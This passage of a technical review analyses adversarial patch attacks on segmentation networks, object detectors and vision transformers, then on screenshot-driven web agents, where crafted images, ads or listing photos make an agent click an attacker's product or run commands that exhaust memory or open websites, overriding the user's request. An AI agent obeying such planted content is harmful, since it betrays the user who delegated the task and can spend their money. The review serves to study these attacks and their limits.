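To measure how far the effect travels, Nakka and Salzmann let the attacker change only static pixels at least d pixels away from every dynamic object. They used 150 images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture. The table gives the share of target pixels that received the attacker's chosen label under the stronger of their two attacks, which limits how much any single pixel can change.

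| Network | Context from | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary convolutions | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolutions | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pooling | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Attention | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

All five networks are vulnerable when the attacker's pixels touch the target. When the gap is 100 pixels, a tenth of the image's width, the attack no longer works on the FCN and hardly works on the DRN, but it still changes how PSPNet and PSANet classify most of the target pixels. The effect often travels further than the distance d in the column heading, because d is measured to the nearest edge of an object and many target pixels lie well inside a car or bus.

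Their other attack limits the total size of the change instead of its maximum. It gives similar results for PSANet, with 66% at 100 pixels and 44% at 150. The PSPNet numbers conflict: the main table, in both the preprint and the published version, has 23% at 100 pixels and 0% at 150, while the preprint's appendix has 56% and 20%. The appendix fits the rest of the data better, but only a rerun could show which figures are correct.

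This attacker is much stronger than someone who rents a billboard, because the attacker computes a new change for each photo, with full knowledge of the photo, and may alter all of the static scene beyond the gap. The changes are also large. With a gap of 50 pixels or more, the largest change in an image averaged between 25% and 47% of the full pixel range, depending on the network. The imperceptible changes that Nakka and Salzmann describe come from tests with no gap or a small one. When the attacker could alter every static pixel by at most 1% of the range, the attack succeeded on 85% of target pixels for PSPNet and PSANet, 79% for DANet, 56% for the DRN and 29% for the FCN.

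A wider gap also leaves the attacker with fewer pixels. Judging by the total size of the changes in the preprint's appendix, the area available at a gap of 150 pixels was roughly a quarter to a third of the area at 50. Some of the decline along each row is therefore due to lost area, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of distance. This matters most for PSPNet, whose global average depends on area alone. Comparing networks within a column is safer, since the attacker had about the same area for each network.

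Objects that are close together in an image can be far apart in the street. A billboard 50 metres behind a pedestrian, for example, can appear right next to them in the photo.

### The field on paper and the field in practice

Nakka and Salzmann explain the results by receptive fields. Networks that use more context have larger ones, so a change can spread further. This can't be the whole explanation if "receptive field" means every pixel that could influence an output. The FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all use the 50-layer version of a network called ResNet as their backbone. (So does DANet according to the published paper, but the preprint's appendix lists the 101-layer version.) As Zhao and colleagues note, ResNet's theoretical receptive field is larger than the input image. The FCN's outputs can therefore probably depend on pixels 100 positions away, so the 0% measured for it in experiments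 isn't guaranteed.

The effective receptive field explains this better. Luo and colleagues use the term for the part of the receptive field that has appreciable influence on an output. In their experiments, they included pixels with more than about 4.6% of the central pixel's influence. They trained a 16-block ResNet to segment street scenes from CamVid, another driving dataset. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after.

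A diameter of 150 means an output depends mainly on pixels within about 75 positions. This was measured on a different network with different photos, but it fits the FCN's results well, which were 2% success at 50 pixels and none at 100. Luo and colleagues also found that dilated convolutions widen the effective field, which agrees with the DRN's 22% success at 50 pixels. Pooling and attention connect distant positions directly, so the effect is no longer limited by the bell-curve decline in influence with distance that stacked convolutions produce.

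An attacker who makes large changes could in principle still reach beyond the effective field. The FCN results are some evidence against this, because the attacker could change each pixel by up to half its range and still failed. Weak gradients should not have slowed the search much, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient here, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far per step as one with a large gradient. But PGD still follows local gradients, and another method might find a large change that works.

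The comparison between the FCN and PSANet is probably the best evidence so far that one design choice can create a long-range effect. PSANet is an FCN with an attention module, and the attack's success rate at 100 pixels is 0% on the FCN and 65% on PSANet. The two networks may differ in more than the attention module, which weakens the comparison a little. The team behind PSANet trained the FCN together with it through an auxiliary loss. In PSPNet, such a loss applies to a second classifier attached to an earlier stage of the backbone. If the FCN is a classifier of this kind, it also lacks some of PSANet's convolutional layers.

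### Are more accurate networks more vulnerable?

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, because both properties come from using more context. The results for their five networks seem at first to support this. Without an attack, the mIoU is 64% for the DRN, 66% for the FCN, 67% for DANet, 72% for PSANet and 73% for PSPNet. The correlation between these scores and the attacks' success rates at 100 pixels is 0.90.

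Five networks is a very small sample, though, and the details fit less well. DANet is only one point more accurate than the FCN, but the attack succeeds on 43% of DANet's target pixels and none of the FCN's. The DRN is less accurate than the FCN and slightly more vulnerable.

The preprint's appendix reports results for a sixth network, a U-Net, that contradict the claim. Nakka and Salzmann trained it themselves because they could not find a ready-made one for their software. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages to gather wide context and then enlarges it again. Theirs reached an mIoU of only 33.7%, yet the attack succeeded on 60% of its target pixels at 100 pixels and 47% at 150, about as often as on PSANet. Including the U-Net changes the correlation from 0.90 to −0.14.

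The U-Net suggests that a network's vulnerability to distant attacks depends on how widely it gathers information rather than on its accuracy, although a poorly trained network may be easy to fool for other reasons, such as low confidence in its correct labels. Using more context often improves accuracy, which would explain why the more accurate of the other five networks are also more vulnerable at a distance. A designer might therefore be able to reduce this vulnerability while keeping most of the accuracy.

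### Attacks from a small area

Nakka and Salzmann also tested attackers with much less of the image, who choose where to make their changes. They divided the static region of each Cityscapes image into blocks of 120 by 60 pixels and added a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ over blocks t of ‖δ_t‖,

where ‖δ_t‖ is the overall size of the change in block t. The penalty grows in proportion to this size from the very first alteration, so a block stays untouched unless altering it helps enough to outweigh the cost. They then kept the blocks with the largest changes and searched again in those alone, without the penalty.

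The table shows success rates for different shares of the static region. The last two rows are for Pascal VOC, where the targets are all foreground objects and the attacker controls the background.

| Network | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| DRN | 23% | 13% | 9% | 4.5% |
| DANet | 64% | 43% | 30% | 21% |
| PSPNet | 70% | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| PSANet | 78% | 71% | 64% | 44% |
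| FCN, Pascal VOC | 32% | 27% | 22% | 12% |
| PSANet, Pascal VOC | 68% | 77% | 80% | 69% |

The preprint's main tables gave the same figures for both datasets, apparently by mistake. The Pascal VOC figures shown here are from the published version, and were already in the preprint's appendix. They make the FCN look less safe than the duplicated figures did, with 12% instead of 1% in the last column.

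On Pascal VOC, the attack on PSANet works better with 10% of the background than with 25%. A perfect search would never do worse with more blocks, since the attacker can leave the extra ones unchanged, so the figures for the larger areas probably understate the attack's strength. The figures also don't measure how far the effect travels, because the chosen blocks can lie right next to the objects.

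Nakka and Salzmann trained a universal patch, a rectangle fixed at the centre of the image, on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others. It could change pixels by up to 0.3 of their range. The aim was to change as many labels as possible rather than to produce particular ones. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels, 11% of PSPNet's, 10% of DANet's, 8% of the DRN's and 4% of the FCN's.

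These figures include the pixels under the patch, so part of the effect is direct. For the FCN, those pixels could account for more than half of the 4%. For PSANet, they can account for at most 2.3 percentage points, so one small rectangle changed most of the labels outside it, in photos the attacker had never used.

But this result didn't hold on Pascal VOC, where a patch of the same relative size changed 8% of PSANet's labels and 7% of the FCN's. A large difference appeared only when the patch covered 9% of the image, changing 56% of PSANet's labels and 20% of the FCN's. Street scenes from a car all have a similar layout, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, which may make it easier to find one patch that works on all of them.

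### Finding the mislabelled pixels

After an indirect attack, the pixels of a mislabelled car are unaltered, so examining them directly reveals nothing. The features that the network computes for them do change, and Nakka and Salzmann built a detector that uses this. For each layer, they recorded the average feature vector μ_c of every class c in the training images, and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features normally vary. A position with features h then gets the score

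C = max over c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

With a single feature, this is a distance in standard deviations. Suppose the feature averages 0 for road and 10 for cars, with a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary car pixel at 9 scores −0.25. If an attack moves it to 4, it is two standard deviations from road and three from cars, and its score of −4 is suspicious. If the attack moves it to 0, it looks like a perfect road pixel. The detector therefore combines the scores from five to seven layers with a small classifier, trained on examples to detect pixels that an attack has changed.

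The area under the ROC curve for recognising an attacked image was 0.87 to 1.00 when the attacker used a few chosen blocks. On the same attacks, an earlier method that compares the labels given to overlapping crops of an image scored 0.50 to 0.59. Another, which reconstructs the photo from the labels and compares it with the original, scored 0.65 to 0.82. Both earlier methods work well when an attack changes the whole label map, but a local attack leaves most of the map normal.

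Locating the mislabelled pixels is harder. For the same attacks, the score per pixel was 0.82 for PSPNet and DANet, 0.89 for the FCN and 0.94 for PSANet. An image of this size has over 500,000 pixels, so a false alarm rate of 5% would flag about 26,000 of them. The detector also did badly on some very faint attacks, scoring only 0.58 per image in one test on the FCN, where the attack had changed 2% of the labels.

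None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could add the feature distances to the loss, much as Yin and colleagues did to defeat the context check on object detectors.

### Billboards and posters

More recent work has focused on patches that someone could place in a street. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises patches as manhole covers and reports that they deceived segmentation and depth-estimation models in a driving simulation. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a patch trained on Cityscapes photos to PIDNet, a network built for real-time segmentation.

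Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues ran the tests most relevant to distance in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They left the patch's own pixels out of the loss to concentrate the search on the rest of the image. They compared each patch with a random one of the same size. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for a patch covering 3.8% of the image. They trained one version of this patch at a fixed position and another with small random shifts and changes of size.

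| Network | No patch | Random patch | Trained with shifts | Trained at a fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 67% | 50% | 45% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 71% | 59% | 42% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 61% | 29% | 21% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 73% | 23% | 0% |

PSPNet is again the most vulnerable of the four networks. ICNet and DDRNet are almost as accurate but much harder to attack, while BiSeNet is the least accurate and the second most vulnerable. This is further evidence that accuracy does not determine vulnerability.

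The patches had much less effect in three dimensions. Nesti and colleagues put them on 7.5-metre-wide billboards at three places in a driving simulator's virtual town and tested every network except PSPNet. The patches trained at a fixed position in the image lowered mIoU by at most 2 points more than a random patch did. New patches, trained for each billboard's exact position and angle, lowered it by 2 to 13 points, and by 6 or less in seven of the nine combinations of network and place.

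Nesti and colleagues also printed an adversarial patch as a poster 2 metres wide and photographed it in a real street. The poster changed a considerable area of ICNet's segmentation map, but not the parts far from the poster, and its effect was weaker when the camera was further away. They conclude that, in most of their realistic tests, the patch affected only its immediate surroundings, and they question whether such attacks matter in practice.

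That conclusion is fair for the networks they tested, but it may not extend to others. They left PSPNet out of the simulator because it is too slow for driving, and ICNet, which they chose for the poster, had seemed the most robust of the four on Cityscapes. They therefore never tested PSANet and PSPNet, the networks with the strongest long-range effects in the digital experiments, against a billboard or a poster.

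## Transformers: how one patch can take over attention

Among the segmentation networks, attacks reached furthest on PSANet, a convolutional network with an attention module. A vision transformer consists mostly of attention, so every part of the image can affect every other part from the first layer on. The strength of the effect depends on what the image contains, including anything an attacker has put there.

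### Cutting the image into tokens

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into squares, typically of 16 by 16 pixels. Researchers call these squares "patches", but this section calls them tiles to avoid confusion with adversarial patches. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the usual next steps. The network flattens each tile into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by learned weights to get a vector of fixed length, and adds information about the tile's position. The result is a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A classifier also has a class token, which gathers information from the other tokens. The network computes the label from this class token.

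Each attention layer updates all the tokens together. From every token i it computes three vectors, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then scores each query against each key,

Z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ over m of exp(Z_im).

Token i then receives Σ over j of α_ij · v_j, a weighted average of all the values.

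The receptive field of every output therefore covers the whole image after one layer, which leaves no gap to protect a distant target.

### How much weight a higher score gives

Suppose all 196 tokens have a score of 0 for some query. Each then gets 1/196 of the weight, or about 0.5%. If an attacker changes one tile to raise its score to 5.3, its exponential goes from 1 to about 200, and its weight becomes 200 / (200 + 195), or about half. At a score of 8, the exponential is 2,981 and the weight is 94%.

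More tokens hardly help the defender, because the score one token needs to get half the attention weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. With 2,500 tokens, that score is 7.8 instead of 5.3.

The example is simplified. A transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, so a patch may dominate one head and not the others. It also has several layers, and residual connections add each layer's output to the token's previous vector, so a token keeps some of its own content even when nearly everything it receives comes from the patch. The example also assumes that the scores start out equal, which they don't in a trained network.

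To do damage, the patch needs a misleading value as well as a large weight. If every value is 2, including the patch's, the average stays at 2 even when the patch has 94% of the weight. If the patch's value were −3 instead, the average would fall to −2.7.

The patch's key must also score highly with many queries at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* when this is possible. If vectors have a single component, with all queries near −1 and all keys near +1, every score is about −1. Moving the patch's key to −5 raises its score to about 5 for every query. If half of the queries were near +1 instead, the same move would lower the patch's score for that half. One key can therefore score highly with all the queries if they form a cluster away from the keys, and Lovisotto and colleagues show examples of such clusters in trained transformers.

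An ordinary gradient search can miss this opportunity. The derivative of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is 0.25 when the patch has half the weight but only 0.005 when it has 1/196 of the weight, so the first small step seems to achieve almost nothing. In the transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore adds a loss on the scores before the softmax. It raises the average score between all queries and the patch's key, and concentrates on the heads and layers where this works best.

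### One altered tile and a whole-image label

Early studies found transformers more robust to adversarial examples than convolutional networks. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found the same for faint changes to the whole image. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1% of its range, the transformer DeiT-S still classified 53.7% of images correctly, compared with 35.0% for the convolutional ResNet-50.

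They then confined the changes to one tile. Their attack picks the tile that receives the most attention in the fifth layer and changes it to raise both the classification loss and the attention the tile receives. ResNets have no attention weights, so for them they chose the tile with the strongest gradients. The table shows accuracy on 2,500 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing classifiers.

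| Change to one tile | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| About 10% of its pixels, no limit on strength | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 78% of its pixels, no limit on strength | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| All pixels, by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| All pixels, by at most 64/255 | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| All pixels, by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| All pixels, no limit on strength | 6.25% | 24.0% |

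The transformer does better when the change to the input is sparse or faint, and worse when it is dense and strong, as an adversarial patch is.

These figures are weaker evidence about the role of attention than the attack's design suggests. The 6.25% also appears in a comparison where Fu and colleagues used only the ordinary classification loss, without the attention term. On the larger DeiT-B, adding that term lowered accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%. Without it, DeiT-B's accuracy under attack was close to ResNet-152's 22.6%, so the larger models showed almost none of the clear gap seen between the smaller ones.

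Fu and colleagues used models that others had trained by different methods. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained each transformer and a ResNet of similar size in the same way. Among images that both models classified correctly, they measured the fooling rate, which is the share that a model misclassified after the image was changed. They compared adversarial tiles with natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, at their highest severity.

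| Altered tiles, out of 196 | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 96, natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 196, natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% |

One adversarial tile thus fooled the transformer more often than natural corruption of the entire image did.

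Attention can explain both halves of the table. A convolution multiplies whatever is in its window by fixed weights, so a noisy tile counts as much as a clean one. In a transformer, a noisy tile tends to produce a key that matches few queries, so the softmax gives it little weight. In Gu and colleagues' attention maps, corrupted tiles on the main object received less attention. But because attention weights depend on what the tiles contain, a tile can also gain weight. An attacker can search for a pattern whose key matches most queries, which random noise is unlikely to produce.

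Gradient maps partly support this account. When the patch covered one tile, the strongest gradient in the image fell inside it for 8.3% of attacks on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet50. The tile contained 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-small, about four times its share of the area, and 0.4% in ResNet50. The patch hardly changed the ResNet's gradient maps, which agrees with what Karmon and colleagues had seen on convolutional classifiers. Even in DeiT-small, most of the gradient stayed outside the patch.

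The best evidence probably comes from two other architectures. Swin computes attention only within local windows, and its fooling rate was about as low as that of convolutional networks. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into tiles and combines information from all of them, but it uses weights fixed in training instead of attention. One adversarial tile fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as one fooled ResNet50. A wide receptive field is therefore not enough to explain DeiT's result, which seems to depend on the input being able to change the weights used to combine the tiles.

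Gu and colleagues also tried to limit this by dividing all scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. With T = 2 in the 196-token example, a score of 5.3 becomes 2.65 and gives the tile 7% of the weight instead of half. This method made DeiT more robust and reduced its ordinary accuracy only slightly. But it sets no firm limit, because a score of 10.6 would bring the tile's weight back to half.

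Patch position matters to an attacker who controls only a corner of the input. Patches fooled DeiT at similar rates wherever they were placed, while ResNets were most vulnerable to patches in the centre, even when the main object was in a corner. Lovisotto and colleagues found the same with their own attack. Moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while DeiT-B's stayed between 11% and 14%.

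The attacks by Gu and colleagues were computed for one image at a time and hardly worked on others. They also depended on how the patch lined up with the tile grid. A patch fooled DeiT-small in 0.3% of cases after being shifted by one pixel, and in about 8% after being shifted by exactly one tile. A misaligned patch can still work if the attacker computes it for that position. Patches computed for random positions off the grid had a fooling rate of 47.9%, compared with 61.5% for aligned ones.

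All these models give one label for the whole image, patch included, so the results have the same limitation as the toaster sticker.

### A corner patch and the detector DETR

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. A ResNet first turns the image into a coarse grid of features, and each grid position becomes a token. After several attention layers process the tokens, a second set of layers starts from learned vectors called object queries. Each query gathers information from the tokens and outputs either one box or "no object". DETR skips the usual step of removing overlapping duplicate boxes, so a false box cannot cause a real one to be deleted during that step.

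The patch was near the top left corner and measured 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image. The attacker computed it separately for each image, with 1,000 steps of PGD, and aimed to turn every detection into "background". The attention loss acted on one token, only in the first layer. The evaluation ignored boxes more than half covered by the patch. Its mAP averages over several overlap thresholds, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for YOLO.

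The four versions of DETR below use either a smaller ResNet (R50) or a larger one (R101), and those marked DC5 use a finer grid. The last column gives the score after the researchers replaced the targeted token with the one from the unpatched image.

| DETR version | No patch | Ordinary loss | With attention loss | One token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
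| R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

The last column is unusually good evidence of an indirect effect. Restoring the token removes most of the damage, even though the patch stays in the image and covers the same pixels. Covering the corner therefore does little damage by itself, and nearly all of the effect on the rest of the image passes through one token out of at least 625. The test doesn't separate the token's key from its value, so part of the damage may come from what the token passes on and not just from the attention weight it gains.

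Restoring the same token after attacks with the ordinary loss raised mAP by about 4 points at most, so those patches must have worked mainly through other tokens. For R101, the attention loss alone, which ignores the detector's output, lowered mAP to 2.05.

The DETR attack had a stronger effect with a smaller patch than any of the experiments on YOLO. Saha and colleagues' per-image patches covered more than twice the area but lowered YOLOv2's score by only about 2 points. The comparison is loose because the datasets, losses and numbers of steps all differ. The DETR experiment used only 100 images and a fixed patch position, and did not test a universal or printed patch, so it doesn't show that an advertiser could get the same effect in scenes they have not seen.

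Distance may still matter in DETR, even though attention has no built-in distance limit. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show attention maps in which a patch affects nearby tokens more than distant ones. They suggest that one patch has trouble matching both objects and background, whose features differ. Their attack is direct, with the patch inside the target's box, so it doesn't measure how far a patch's effect reaches.

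### Attention limited to a few points

Many later detectors don't compare every query with every key. In deformable attention, each token predicts a small number of points, for example four, and combines the features there. This saves a lot of computation and removes the competition between keys that the DETR attack exploits, because a key that matches many queries has no effect on those that don't sample its location.

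Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* that the older kind of attack had little effect on Deformable DETR. They then attacked the model's choice of sampling points. One patch changes the features of other tokens so that their sampling points move towards a second patch, which supplies the misleading content. With patches covering less than 0.4% of the image, average precision fell to 0.

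Alam and colleagues may have overstated the danger. They put no limit on the noise within the patches, and if this allowed values that no real pixel can have, the result has the same problem as DPatch. They also spread the patches over the image without keeping them off the objects, so some of the effect may come directly from patches that cover objects.

The same study also attacked a system that merges the views of seven cameras. The attack again succeeded when only some of the cameras' images contained patches. Tokens from one view can sample points in all the others. This suggests that an attacker visible to one camera could affect what the system detects through the other cameras.

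Deformable attention is not robust in general, either. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) scrambled the attention weights of DINO-Swin-L, a detector with deformable attention, by changing every pixel by at most 8/255. The detector's score fell from 56.8 to 1.4. Their attacker controls the whole image, so this result shows how sensitive the weights are, but not how far the effects of a local change can spread.

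### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

Whether transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks depends on the attack and on how the models were trained. An attacker who knows the weights, can make strong changes to one small area and can tailor the patch to the image seems to do better against models with global attention. When the changes are faint or scattered, convolutional networks are often more vulnerable.

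Training can matter as much as architecture. When Fu and colleagues attacked a single tile with changes of at most 8/255, DeiT-Ti was 57.6% accurate and ResNet-18 was 45.3% accurate. With nearly the same limit, Gu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, fooling the same kind of transformer 11.2% of the time and the ResNet 2.9%. Training may explain the contradiction, because only Gu's models shared a training method, although Gu's search also ran for many more steps. In a separate test on small images, Gu and colleagues added group normalisation, a way of rescaling features, to a ResNet-18 that already standardised its weights. This raised the fooling rate from 51.3% to 71.1% and barely changed ordinary accuracy.

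*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) also compares models under a common training setup, and reports that convolutional networks can be as robust to patch attacks as transformers when trained with the transformers' methods. This conflicts with Gu's finding that transformers do worse. Both studies tried to equalise the training, so the difference in results probably comes from the attacks.

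Adversarial training narrows the gap as well. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy with one attacked tile from 4.0% to 22.5%, and ResNet-18's from 12.7% to 23.5%. With two attacked tiles, the transformer was still less accurate, at 6.3% against the ResNet's 11.6%. The training lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 6 points for the transformer and 12 for the ResNet.

In a recent test on object detectors, the transformer was the hardest to attack. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack that needs only the detector's output scores. For each image, it searches for a patch position and pattern, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. The attack counts as successful if the highest confidence for the image's original top class falls by at least 0.25,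 to 0.10 or less.

| Detector | Type | Success, adaptive size | Median patch area | Success, fixed 3.7% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Convolutional, single-pass | 77.5% | 8.3% | 48.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Convolutional, two-stage | 89.7% | 0.9% | 66.2% |
| YOLOS | Transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% | 36.0% |

These patches may cover the objects they hide. The search uses each position's distance from objects and overlap with them, and favours positions near objects. In the printed test, the patch was on the bottle that the detector was meant to miss. PatchBandit therefore provides no evidence about indirect attacks. It also doesn't target attention, so YOLOS might do worse against an attack that does.

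The results for Faster R-CNN are inconsistent. They list a confidence drop of 0.075, but an attack that lowers confidence by at least 0.25 on 89.7% of images must have a larger average drop. This makes the exact ranking uncertain, particularly for Faster R-CNN.

Attackers may not need a separate method for each architecture. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional person detectors also mislead transformer classifiers. But it leaves comparisons with random and non-adversarial patches to future work, so it's unclear whether some of the errors come from simply covering part of the image.

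Much of the research on patches still concerns convolutional detectors. The review *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* examined 107 papers and found 26 that used a specific detector architecture. Of these, 21 used YOLO and four used transformer-based or similar detectors.

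## Web agents that act on screenshots

A web agent carries out requests in a browser, such as buying a brightly coloured guitar that isn't too expensive. The agents in this section use a vision-language model, a transformer that outputs text. The model receives a screenshot of the page and selects what to click. The screenshot may combine content from the site, its advertisers and many sellers. A seller can't edit a competitor's listing, but can take the competitor's sale by misleading the agent, which has the user's permission to buy from either.

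### From a screenshot to a click

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, divide each step an agent takes into four stages:

1. The agent takes a screenshot and lists the elements it could act on, such as buttons and product cards. It gives each one a label, for example a letter, and some agents also draw the labels on the screenshot.
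2. The model receives the user's request, the earlier actions, the screenshot and the list. It writes a reply, perhaps some reasoning followed by an instruction to click element C.
3. An ordinary program searches the reply for the label and the action, and discards the rest.
4. The program looks up which element has the label C on this page and tells the browser to click it. The page changes, and the agent takes a new screenshot.

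In some agents, the model gives the coordinates of the click instead of choosing from a list. SeeAct, a research agent that several studies attack, runs its model twice, first to describe the next action in words and then to pick the matching element using the page's HTML.

The attacker wants a particular reply y, which is a series of tokens (here, pieces of words). The model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, so the attacker minimises

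L = −Σ over j of log P( y_j | y_1, …, y_(j−1), request, screenshot ).

A long reply is harder to force than a short one. If every token has a probability of 99%, a reply of 10 tokens appears in full 90% of the time, but one of 100 tokens only 37% of the time.

### How an action differs from a label or a box

Like an image classifier, an agent produces one output for the whole input, in this case an action for the page, so the target mask F doesn't apply. If the seller of guitar B gets the agent to click B, the agent passes over guitar C, although nobody has changed C's pixels. This doesn't prove that the model misjudged C, because B may simply have beaten C for the only output, as with the toaster sticker.

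There is stronger evidence that an attack has an effect outside the attacker's region when the agent clicks something outside that region or runs a command unrelated to anything on the screen. If the attack makes the agent buy the attacker's product, a competitor loses the sale whether or not the attack had such an effect.

A web agent may spend money or download a file, and its actions change the next screenshot, so one mistake can lead to others. Agents also read text, unlike the detectors in earlier sections, so an attacker can write a message to the agent instead of searching for a pattern of pixels.

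### Four attackers with different amounts of control

The main studies of pixel attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker controls. In *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), which presents the attack later renamed WebInject, the attacker controls the whole page. In *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls one image on the screen, called a malicious image patch. In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls an ad slot or a merchant's block on a trusted site. Han and colleagues' WebMirage attack alters one listing photo. All four attackers know the model's weights.

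| Attack | Controlled region | Knowledge of the rest of the screen | Action the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject | Whole page | Complete | A click at a chosen point |
| Malicious image patches | One image, about a seventh of the screen | Typical screens, with the image in a fixed place | A chosen command |
| MIRAGE | About 300 × 300 pixels | The exact screenshot and request | A chosen next step |
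| WebMirage | One listing photo | The type of page, but not the photo's position or neighbours | A click on the attacker's listing |

WebInject's attacker owns the website or has broken into it, and may change every pixel by up to 16/255. The result is an ordinary adversarial example, like the publisher's overlay against the ad blocker. The main technical obstacle is that a computer converts a page's colours to suit the monitor, so the screenshot doesn't contain the exact pixel values the page specifies. Wang, Bloch and colleagues trained a network to imitate this conversion, which let them compute gradients through it.

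On 212 real and 500 synthetic pages, agents based on five open models clicked the point the attacker chose between 96.3% and 97.5% of the time. Perturbations made without accounting for the colour conversion never worked. Each perturbation was made for one page, one request and one action, although rewording the request made little difference.

Dai and colleagues got lower success rates with WebInject. They had no official code, so they rebuilt the attack and ran it against SeeAct, where it produced the intended action in 17% to 75% of tasks, depending on the model. The rebuilt version or the different agent and tasks could explain the gap.

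### One image that overrides the request

Aichberger and colleagues attacked an agent that controls a whole Windows computer. The attacker's image is either part of the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. It is meant to make the model write a complete command, 33 or 52 tokens long, which the agent's software runs immediately. One command exhausts the computer's memory and the other opens a website. A successful image overrides the user's request and the other content on the screen, since the commands are unrelated to either.

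The first images, each computed for one request and one screenshot, depended heavily on the rest of the screen. They worked 57% to 100% of the time on new requests with the same screenshot, if the model always chose its most likely token. They never worked on new screenshots, which differed only in the position of the icons or the other posts in the feed.

Averaging solved this problem for the attacker, as it did for universal patches. Aichberger and colleagues computed each new image over 12 requests and 12 screenshots. On requests and screenshots they had not used, these images always worked when the model chose its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

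The image stayed in the same place throughout these tests. The icons didn't cover the patch on the wallpaper, and the post was always the first in the feed. The images were less reliable in the middle of a task. When the agent first had to open a browser and find the social media site, the images worked on 67% of new screens for one command and 42% for the other, again with the agent always choosing the most likely token.

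### An ad slot on a trusted site

An advertiser on somebody else's site controls only a small part of the screenshot. Dai and colleagues used 163 tasks on screenshots of real websites and marked a region of about 300 by 300 pixels on each, roughly a tenth of the picture. Their attack redraws the region with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. Gradients from the agent's model steer each step towards the reply the attacker wants. The attack then changes the darkest 30% of the region's pixels by up to 16/255, because people are less likely to notice changes there.

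| Agent and model | Model describes the wanted action | Agent also picks the wanted element |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL | One stage only | 98.5% |

The second column is more relevant, since a description does no harm if the agent can't match it to an element. For Llama 3.2, a quarter of the apparent successes fail at that step.

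Dai and colleagues' explanation is that the softmax gives the ad's tokens more attention than the competing tokens. They show an attention map in which attention shifts to the ad, but describe it only as a reference because attention in these models is complicated.

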